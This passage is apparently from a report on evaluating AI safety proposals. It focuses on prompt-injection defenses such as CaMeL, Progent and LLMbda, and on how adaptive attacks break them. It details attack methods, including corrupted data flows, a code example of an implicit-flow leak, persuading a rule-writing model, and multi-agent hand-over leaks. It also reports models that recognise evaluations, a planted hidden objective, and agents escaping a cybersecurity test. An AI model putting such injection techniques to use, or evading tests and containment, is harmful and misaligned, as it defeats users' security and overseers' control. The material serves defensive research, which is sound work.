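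The search attacker could read the agent's output and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. A stranger who plants text on a web page normally sees neither. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tested an attacker with less access and at most 260 queries per task. This attacker succeeded 22 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96 percent in the earlier study, though standard injection templates failed outright. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the best template.

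The success rate depends heavily on what the attacker can see, so a proposal's threat model should specify this. Authors should be slow to assume that attackers will see little, because attackers can often practise on their own copy of a defense. Chen and colleagues also found that injections developed on some tasks and models worked on others. The researchers trained their attacker to leave the user's task intact, and on some models the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks under attack than without one. A user might therefore have no reason to suspect an attack.

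### A contest with human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read the text, and then revised it. A success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, which gave people a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

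The participants beat every challenge, although most of their submissions failed. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1 percent without it. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.4 percent even though attackers beat every challenge.

People and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. This comparison gives the people an advantage, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29, and only one of them beat the search, succeeding in 75 percent.

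Developers and governments now take part in such contests together. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped write a report on a large public prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026).

### What a clean static test shows

If a defense blocks all 300 published injections in a test, that puts the attack success rate below about 1 percent, but only for injections drawn in the same way. An attacker who has read about the defense will choose injections differently. Testing one malicious email 300 times has much the same limit.

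AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 80 test cases, even though the model had no defense. Zero successes in 80 would normally put the true success rate below about 4 percent, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of cases. A developer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini could have run the fixed attack, seen no successes and credited the filter.

Fixed lists of attacks also become less useful as tests as developers use them. Many designers build known attacks into a defense, for example by training on them, and then test it on similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

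*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, reports another benchmark, in which attacking models faced defending models in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time with only the attacker's first message. When the attacker could read each response and try again for up to 15 rounds, the rate rose to between 8.3 and 19 percent. Repetition alone could explain part of this increase, since 15 independent tries at 1 percent each would produce at least one success about 14 percent of the time. But if the first-round rate was really close to zero, most of the increase must have come from adapting.

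Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The defending models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3 and 11.1 percent, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and only 7 percent against GPT-5.4. An operator whose application resembled that scenario would have learned little from the overall rates.

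Existing tests leave out some attacks. For example, an attacker can plant text in an agent's long-term memory that affects its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated task. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have classified some differently.

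### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of attack success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table below compares some of them with the rates we would expect if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. For Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would then be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38 percent.

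| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts: reported | 10 attempts: if independent | 100 attempts: reported | 100 attempts: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99% |

The reported success rates rise steeply with more attempts, but less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. This is probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt against Opus 4.5 has a 7.5 percent chance of success on 63 percent of the targets and no chance on the rest. An attacker would then succeed 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 34 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred, almost exactly matching the chart. Other mixtures would fit too, and a target that resists a hundred attempts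 may fail on the thousandth. But if something like this is right, the 4.7 percent average includes many targets on which an attacker who keeps trying is almost certain to succeed.

These attacks were not adaptive either. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, the security company Gray Swan took them from a pool that expert attackers had built up against various models, choosing those that worked on several. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed collections can give "a false sense of security" and also reports tests with Shade, an adaptive attacker. In coding tasks with extended thinking, which gives the model more time to reason, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.3 percent with one attempt and 10 percent with 200. Against the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 17.7 and 70 percent. That is a large improvement within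 one family of models, with no added safeguards.

When Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its screen, again with extended thinking, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per target. But all the 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of one-fourteenth, so it probably had only 14 targets, and zero successes out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. According to VentureBeat, its February 2026 system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, reported that computer-use attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent with 200, or 57.1 percent with 200 attempts and safeguards on. A better attack is a likely explanation for the increase, though the model had also changed. In coding, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

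More recent figures are lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Zero out of 129 is much stronger evidence than zero out of 14, and would put the rate below about 2 percent for similar scenarios and attackers. The result could still change when somebody builds a better attacker, as the computer-use result apparently did.

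Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a tester can do to show that a defense works is to try as hard as possible to break it, and fail. To judge such a failure, a reviewer needs to know how many times the tester tried, what the tester could see, and whether the tester changed tactics in response to the defense.

Not all developers publish how attack success rises with repeated attempts. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic did so for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

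### Why text is harder to test than pictures

Rando and colleagues argue that testers of language models usually lack three things that testers of image defenses have: a clear definition of a successful attack, a limit on how far the attacker may change the input, and a known calculation for finding strong attacks.

Jailbreak defenses are hard to score because someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Some of these judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that fools the defense may also fool the judge, so that the tester records a successful attack as a failed one. In the extreme case, a designer uses the same judge inside the defense to block bad answers, and the defense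 then gets a perfect score by definition, even if harmful answers get through.

Automated attackers exploit bad scoring too. In the tests of StruQ, the attacking model had to make the target print a certain phrase, and it learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. The repetition raised the attacker's score without revealing anything about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

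Success is easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, since a tester can check whether the agent sent the email the attacker asked for. But the test needs a realistic work environment with files, accounts and tools, which take a lot of work to build. An attacker may also write anything, at any length, anywhere the agent might look. Image researchers can compare defenses fairly by limiting attackers to small pixel changes, but there is no equivalent limit for text.

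Repeating someone else's test is also difficult. Developers update commercial models without announcing it and often patch them against newly published attacks, so an outsider who tries an attack a month later may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues accept that defenses may have improved against typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst ones. They wrote in early 2025, before the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, which suggest that progress is not limited to typical attacks. Their distinction is still useful because an operator who faces a determined attacker needs the worst-case figure, which testers find hardest to measure.

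### What a breakable defense is worth

A defense that an expert can break may still stop most attackers. Nasr and colleagues make this point about filters, which are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. In their contest, the defense MELON sharply reduced the share of successful submissions on one model, even though someone eventually got past it. But the contest figures are noisy. On another model, 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3 percent without it, perhaps because different people attempted the two versions.

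Anthropic tested the browser extension for Claude with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 percent for Opus 4.5, and from 13.8 to 1.9 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are shares of the injections that the model encountered, so the share of environments where the attacker eventually succeeded could be considerably higher.

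Defenses can also make an assistant less useful. With no defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, the filter that best resisted attacks, it completed 39 percent, and attackers still succeeded 71 percent of the time. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it stopped very few adaptive attacks. The attacks also got past combinations of filters. Few companies would pay for an assistant that fails at most of its work, so a reviewer should ask for the task completion rate and the attack success rate together.

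Willison thinks developers should design applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. Filters are still useful under that assumption, but developers shouldn't rely on them to stop such an attacker. Suppose a company receives 1,000 injections a month copied from the internet. A filter that stops 95 percent of them prevents 950 attacks a month, so it is well worth having. But if a competitor hires someone for a week to steal one contract, that person may get past the filter in an afternoon.

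These two studies do not establish a failure rate of 20 out of 20, because the same defense may appear in both and neither group drew its sample at random. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs that enforce rules outside the model, because their attack would have failed automatically in most of the chosen tasks. The record applies mainly to defenses that depend on a model or a filter to recognise or ignore hostile text. Anyone proposing an unbuilt defense of that kind should explain why an attacker who has read the proposal could not do to it what attackers did to MELON.

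## One architecture from sketch to attack: separating planning from untrusted text

Most of the defenses attackers broke in 2025 relied on a model or a filter to notice hostile text. Some designers instead assume the text will fool the model, and put rules outside the model to limit what it can do then. One such idea began as a blog post in April 2023. By October 2026 other people had turned it into working systems, proved theorems about it and attacked it, so its history shows what a reviewer could have known at each point.

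### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, can use tools such as email but receives only what the user types. The reader, or quarantined model, processes emails and web pages but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the planner's instructions and stores untrusted text in named variables.

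Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. It knows the variable's name but has seen none of the email.
3. The controller gives the email to the reader and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2.
4. The planner tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

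If the email contains an order to delete the whole inbox, the reader may well try to obey, but it has no way to delete anything. The planner could delete the inbox but never receives the order. The main attraction of the design is that it makes no difference how persuasive the order is. As an exception to the separation, Willison allowed the planner to receive the reader's answer if the controller can check it against a fixed list, such as a set of email categories.

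Willison had not built the system and called the solution "pretty bad". A single programming mistake that let untrusted text through to the planner would undo all the protection. Users might paste hostile text into their own requests. Willison also warned against chaining, in which one model's output becomes another's prompt, because an injection could pass from one model to the next.

### A safe plan with a corrupted address

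Two years later Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found a flaw in the pattern and proposed a repair called CaMeL. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

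The planner produces the correct steps: find the notes, extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But the reader extracts them from the notes, so a hostile line there can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

The two-model pattern protects the control flow (which actions happen and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass from one action to the next). Willison's email example could not have exposed this flaw, because the reader's output only appears on the user's screen. A reviewer could have found it in 2023 without a prototype, by picking a scenario in which the reader's output feeds into another action and asking who controls that output.

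### How CaMeL handles the same request

CaMeL keeps the planner and the reader, and adds a record of where every value came from. The planner first turns the request into a short program, before any model has opened the notes. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name    = ask_reader("document Bob wants", notes)
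file    = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The language is a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs each line of the program and calls the tools.

As it does so, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Values computed from other values inherit their labels. Here `address` comes from the notes, so it is as untrusted as the notes.

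Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy for `send_email` might allow a message to a known contact who is permitted to read the attachment, and ask the user about anyone else. If a hostile line has replaced Bob's address, the policy stops the call because the new address is unfamiliar and came from an untrusted source. It doesn't have to recognise the line as hostile.

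This policy would still allow some tampering. The attacker could change the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, and Bob would receive the wrong file.

Policies that check one call at a time also can't express every rule. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes, a rule that no single call breaks. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs, though it may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

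### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves out

CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in many of these tests, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. These are CaMeL's published figures as reported by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. An earlier version of the CaMeL paper gave a lower completion rate. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which developers usually pay for a model.)

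*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but two attacks outside it did. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed, which would cost the user money. In the other, the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching test counted the quotation as a successful attack, which looks like a scoring error.

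Debenedetti and colleagues also excluded attacks that produce only text, such as a misleading summary. They demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system, one of which works by triggering an error. They wrote that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved", that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

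This was much better evidence than the 2023 post offered, and some of the people behind CaMeL, including Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking other people's defenses. But there was no proof that CaMeL's interpreter always labels values correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned that Python's error handling and other features make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

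### A leak through a branch not taken

Garby and colleagues found such a failure in the interpreter. Suppose an agent manages a bank account whose balance is secret. CaMeL blocks a program that simply says "if the balance is above the threshold, email an outsider", because the decision to send depends on a secret. The following version, reconstructed from their description, gets around the block:

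```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old label.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > threshold: tmp = False` | Runs, so `tmp` becomes False and secret | Skipped, so `tmp` stays True and public |
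| `if tmp: rich = False` | Skipped, so `rich` stays True and public | Runs, so `rich` becomes False but stays public |
| `if rich: send_email(...)` | Sends the email | Sends nothing |

In both cases `rich` is public when the program reaches the last line, so the policy blocks nothing. Yet the email goes out exactly when the balance is high. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described the original version of this trick in 1974.

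An outsider can't easily exploit this, because CaMeL's planner writes the program without reading untrusted text. The planner would have to write a program like this by accident, or after the user pasted in a hostile request. However, Nikolaou and colleagues say CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even when an attacker has corrupted the plan, and this program gets past those policies.

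The other leak is outside the interpreter. When a run fails, an ordinary Python loop starts another one, and CaMeL doesn't track the information that reaches that loop. If a policy blocks a run only when the balance is above some amount, the failure reveals one yes-or-no fact about the balance. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak that small. But each run can test a different amount, and 20 tests are enough to identify any whole-dollar balance up to about a million.

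A benchmark of malicious emails would probably not reveal either leak. Garby and colleagues found them by asking whether the labels were correct for every possible program, as a proof requires.

### A proof that covers the running code

Garby and colleagues' alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and every operation, including a request to a language model, passes labels on. They used the proof-checking software Lean to prove a theorem about every program in the language, including those a model writes during a run.

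The theorem compares two situations that differ only in things hidden from some observer, such as a secret balance. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome *q* in each situation. The theorem states that some ω exists for which

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1. Then ω cannot exceed either of them, so μ and ν must be identical, and the observer learns nothing about the secret. Some runs may never finish, or may stop because they broke a policy, and the observer can learn a little from these. The differences between μ and ν, added up over all outcomes, are at most the share of such runs in one situation plus their share in the other. If such runs make up 2 percent of the total in one situation and 4 percent in the other, the differences add up to at most 6 percentage points.

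The same theorem applies to prompt injection if we treat the attacker's text as the hidden part and let the observer see only values labelled as trusted. The attacker's text then can't influence those values, except by stopping the run.

The theorem describes the same interpreter that calls the model, so it avoids the common problem of proving something about one system and deploying another. Developers still have to label their data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The tests also used tools simulated inside the language, while real tools would be outside it.

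If the labels were applied strictly, an agent could not pay any bill it had read, because the amount and the payee come from an untrusted document. LLMbda therefore lets the planner "endorse" a value, which relabels it as trusted. The planner has to do this when it writes the program, before the agent reads anything from outside. For programs that endorse values, the theorem still guarantees that secrets are protected, but not that untrusted text has no influence on trusted values. Instead of using CaMeL's retry loop, the agent tests its program on made-up data until it works before running it on the real account.

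Garby and colleagues tested the agent on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, with nine attacks on each task, three models and three repetitions, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. In that task, the user asks the agent to pay whatever a file says to pay, and the attacker has rewritten the file. The CaMeL paper excludes this kind of case from its threat model. A record of where data came from cannot show that the payment is illegitimate, because the user did ask the agent to trust the file. When the researchers removed the planner's ability to endorse values, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer complete that task for honest users either.

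The figure of 2 in 1,296 overstates how well the labels were tested. In 873 runs, the attack needed an action that the planner's program would never include, so the two-model pattern would generally have stopped it without labels. The labels mattered in at most the other 423 runs, and all the attacks came from a fixed list.

The same tests showed a high cost for CaMeL's policies:

| Agent, using GPT-5.2 | Banking tasks completed without an attack |
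|---|---|
| The LLMbda agent | 75% |
| CaMeL with its policies off | 67% |
| CaMeL with its policies on | 37.5% |

With only 16 tasks, each figure could be off by about 20 percentage points or more. The figures also aren't comparable with CaMeL's 77 percent, which came from a wider set of tasks and a different model. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

With its policies off, CaMeL failed twice in a way that the two-model pattern should have prevented. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named, so the attacker could choose the action.

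### An adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that the evidence for CaMeL and similar systems came mostly from tests against fixed lists of attacks. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in such tests. Narisetty's group tried an adaptive attack on Progent, one of the systems similar to CaMeL.

Progent can work with an existing agent. It checks each tool call against rules that specify which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes rules for each task and can update them while the agent works. *Progent* (2025) describes tests with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its designers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and that their own adaptive attacks succeeded between about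 0.5 and 4.2 percent of the time.

The rule-writer was the obvious target because it is the only part of the defense that persuasive text can influence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that described the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, hoping the rule-writer would add it to the permitted actions.

| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
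|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly reduced the attack success rate, but the last column is weak evidence that it can resist a determined attacker. An attacker who knows the defense could still use the standard attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse on average is probably a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey it. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because no attack worked there even without it.

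The test was also small. It used one 7-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-7B), the first eight tasks in each setting, and one attack template, repeated over three runs. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45 to 27 percent and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. They have not yet tested an attack that uses only permitted actions.

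*AutoDojo* adds a second result in Progent's favour. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five defenses kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. Attacks found by automated search succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, and against the filter PIGuard the rate rose from 0 to 28 percent. But the search used only feedback on whether each attempt had worked, without information about which defense was in place, so an attacker who had read Progent's rules might do better.

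When safety rules sit outside the model, testers can skip the work of fooling the agent and assume that the attacker already controls it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts the attacker's exact tool call into the agent's run. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which puts an agent inside a compartment enforced by an operating system's core, uses a script to play an attacker in full control of the agent. The results of such tests don't depend on the tester's skill at writing persuasive prompts. Testers could apply the same method to CaMeL by giving the attacker control of the reader but not the planner, which the design trusts. Reviewers should ask for such a test whenever a proposal promises safety even if the model is fooled, since it needs only a script and a prototype of the gate.

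### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A plan written before the agent reads anything can't include a step that only the reading reveals. Someone buying a product online may have to log in first, and then find a one-time code in their email. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*. Their benchmark has 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, and all of them need it. These are the results with GPT-4o:

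| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (a plan that the system can revise) | 30% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also scored zero on both measures with the three other models in the main comparison, as would an assistant that did nothing. Progent completed 3 to 25 percent of tasks, depending on the model, because its rules became too strict when there were many tools to choose from.

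The test put CaMeL at a disadvantage in some ways. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that break a fixed plan, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't show how often it would fail in an ordinary office. They also told every agent to finish without seeking confirmation, although CaMeL handles doubtful cases partly by asking the user. Three of them had helped design DRIFT, a rival that did better.

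Even so, the basic finding is probably right. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of the six AgentDojo tasks that need replanning, while an undefended agent completed 25.7 percent of them. Some of the same researchers produced this result, but others have since found the same weakness. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that most of CaMeL agents' failures at ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

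AutoDojo's results make this limit more serious, because its attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever some message said. A planner can't turn those requests into a fixed program, so CaMeL protects users in the most dangerous cases largely by failing to do what they asked. People who need that work done may switch to an agent with no defense.

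### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether several CaMeL agents are still safe when they work together. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped design CaMeL.

In their example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent, summarises them, and asks a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the planted text as untrusted data, so their plans don't change. The coordinator then sends the notification agent a message containing the request and the summary. The notification agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan.

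Every agent ran CaMeL correctly, but the applicants' details still leaked. This closely resembles the chaining problem that Willison warned about in 2023. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that any system of this type with at least two agents and one untrusted source has the flaw if users can make fairly ordinary requests.

A test with fixed attacks would barely have revealed the weakness in the hand-over between agents. The team ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, and the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent with no defense and 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent. All the remaining successes came from the hand-over, and an attacker who knew that would concentrate on it, but an operator who saw only the 0.2 percent might have considered the problem solved. The fixed attacks were also too weak to test some models. None of them worked on GPT-5.5, even without a defense.

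The repair gives each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after this change. In a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent had already lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than 1 point for the strongest models. The repaired system still has the branch leak because it uses CaMeL's interpreter, but it has no retry loop.

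### What each stage added

| Stage | What people learned | Why they had not learned it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch, 2023 | An assistant can plan without reading untrusted text | Nobody had described the separation |
| Attack on paper, 2025 | A safe plan can carry a corrupted address | The original scenario ended with text on a screen |
| Prototype and static tests, 2025–26 | Protection costs tokens and completed tasks, and a fixed plan fails when the agent has to replan | There was no code to run, and then the first benchmark had few such tasks |
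| Proof, 2026 | The interpreter mislabels some values, and separately safe agents can be unsafe together | Fixed attacks rarely or never triggered these failures |
| Adaptive attack, 2026 | One attempt to persuade Progent's rule-writer failed | Earlier independent tests used attacks that ignored the rules |

Each later stage adds to the earlier evidence rather than replacing it. Running an agent on banking tasks shows how many it can complete, which the proof about LLMbda could not do, but no number of tasks could show that the labels are always right. Testing against adaptive attacks has hardly begun. Nasr and colleagues left designs of this kind out of their study, and several of the people best qualified to attack CaMeL helped to create it.

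### Better odds than a filter

An unbuilt design that enforces rules outside the model deserves more initial confidence than an unbuilt filter, at least for the narrow claim that hostile text can't cause an action the rules forbid. An attacker can get an email past a filter by rewording it, but rewording doesn't affect a rule that checks only where an address came from. The attacker instead has to find a wrong label, an unwatched route or a harmful action that the rules permit. Once engineers know about such a hole, they can often close it for good. For example, the separate input for data closed the one in hand-overs between agents.

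The odds that a first version will be secure should still be modest. Willison's sketch had a serious hole, Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL, and CaMeL needed another repair when people connected several agents. A funder should expect to pay for at least one round of attack and repair. The finished system is also less likely than many filters to do enough useful work, so a proposal that reports no completion rate omits the figure most likely to rule it out.

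The advantage also shrinks if a model supplies the facts that the rules depend on, for example by labeling the documents that Ahn's gate should treat as confidential.

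## Judging proposals for systems that do not exist yet

Debenedetti and colleagues could build CaMeL two years after Willison's sketch because it needed only ordinary language models. Other proposals concern AI systems far more capable than any that exist, so nobody can yet attack them in the setting they are designed for. The researchers who make these proposals reasonably ask reviewers not to wait for attack results, but reviewers then need another way to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

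### The case against waiting for attacks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines developers who are about to switch on an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He asks why they think it will behave well. He wants grounds for better-than-even confidence, not a proof.

The developers might have reviewed the AI's plan and approved it. They might understand its internal reasoning well enough to know that it never considered harming anyone. Or they might point to precedent, because they have run the AI on many similar tasks and trained out the failures. Attack testing provides evidence of precedent, and Soares thinks precedent will fail for the tasks that matter most, since they have no safe practice version. An AI with goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well in practice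 once it could tell practice from the real thing. (Soares is pessimistic about the other two answers as well, though least so about understanding the AI's reasoning.)

Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit laboratory founded by Yoshua Bengio, has published a related experiment on open models from three families. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, either by switching some off or by adding noise, then asked the model which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off signals in this way during training, so a model might be able to tell from the disturbance that it is being trained. This does not show that models hide their intentions. But a weak model could pass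 a safety test simply because it can't recognise the test, and its pass would be little evidence about a stronger model that can.

How much harm a failure could do also matters. When Carlini broke Sabre, its developers released another version, and nobody was hurt. If an AI could gain lasting control over the people who built it, those people might not get to try a second version. This part of Soares's case assumes, as Soares openly states, that the first very capable systems could overpower everyone else. If AI systems improve gradually and many of them have similar abilities, the early failures should be smaller.

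### The case for experiment

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argues that before any AI causes a catastrophe, less capable systems will fail for the same underlying reason, and people will notice, work out the cause and fix it. An AI that deceives its developers must also have learned at some point that deception is useful, and the developers could catch it then.

Shah's critics reply that a goal can work well in a weak system and fail only when a stronger system finds a loophole. Developers may also patch a symptom without fixing its cause. Shah has conceded that this argument could not justify more than 99 percent confidence.

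The escape of OpenAI's agents from a cybersecurity test in 2026 provides some evidence for each side. It was an early warning that people survived, as Shah would expect, but OpenAI took weeks to recognise how serious the escape was.

Anyone who distrusts experiments has to rely on arguments, and untested arguments have no better record, as the proof of OCB2 and the entries to the ELK contest showed. If alignment is harder than defending image classifiers, as Carlini warned, untested arguments about it are likely to contain more mistakes. Being hard to test can excuse a proposal's lack of results, but it doesn't make the proposal more likely to work.

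So a reviewer should ask which parts of a proposal really need the future AI. Usually some parts don't.

### Three substitutes for a direct test

A **toy implementation** is a small version of the proposed mechanism. If it fails, the author has found a problem with little effort. If it works, the author has shown that the mechanism can work when the task is simple and the AI is weak, but not that it will work with harder tasks and more capable AI.

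Researchers can also have **people stand in for the AI**. People are useful for finding flaws in a design that depends on argument or persuasion because they can invent excuses, change the subject or exploit badly written rules, often in ways the designer did not foresee. However, if a few paid participants fail to break a design, that is only weak reassurance, because an advanced AI could search far longer and use strategies no person would think of.

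A **testbed** recreates the hard part of the problem in a setting where the researchers know the right answer. To learn whether a method keeps an AI honest on questions nobody can check, they might train the AI on questions a ten-year-old can check, then test it on questions only a specialist can check. The result measures how well the developers' tools work, as a wind tunnel tests part of an aircraft before anyone flies it.

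Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a testbed of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. This is encouraging evidence for the auditing tools, and it shows how much access matters. But a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. On TrojAI, a benchmark of models with planted triggers, some methods did well by searching for simple patterns, because most of the triggers happened to be simple.

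### Debate and the hidden faulty step

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to supervise an AI on questions too hard for people to judge alone. Two AIs give competing answers and take turns arguing, and a person decides who won. Training rewards each AI for winning. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one.

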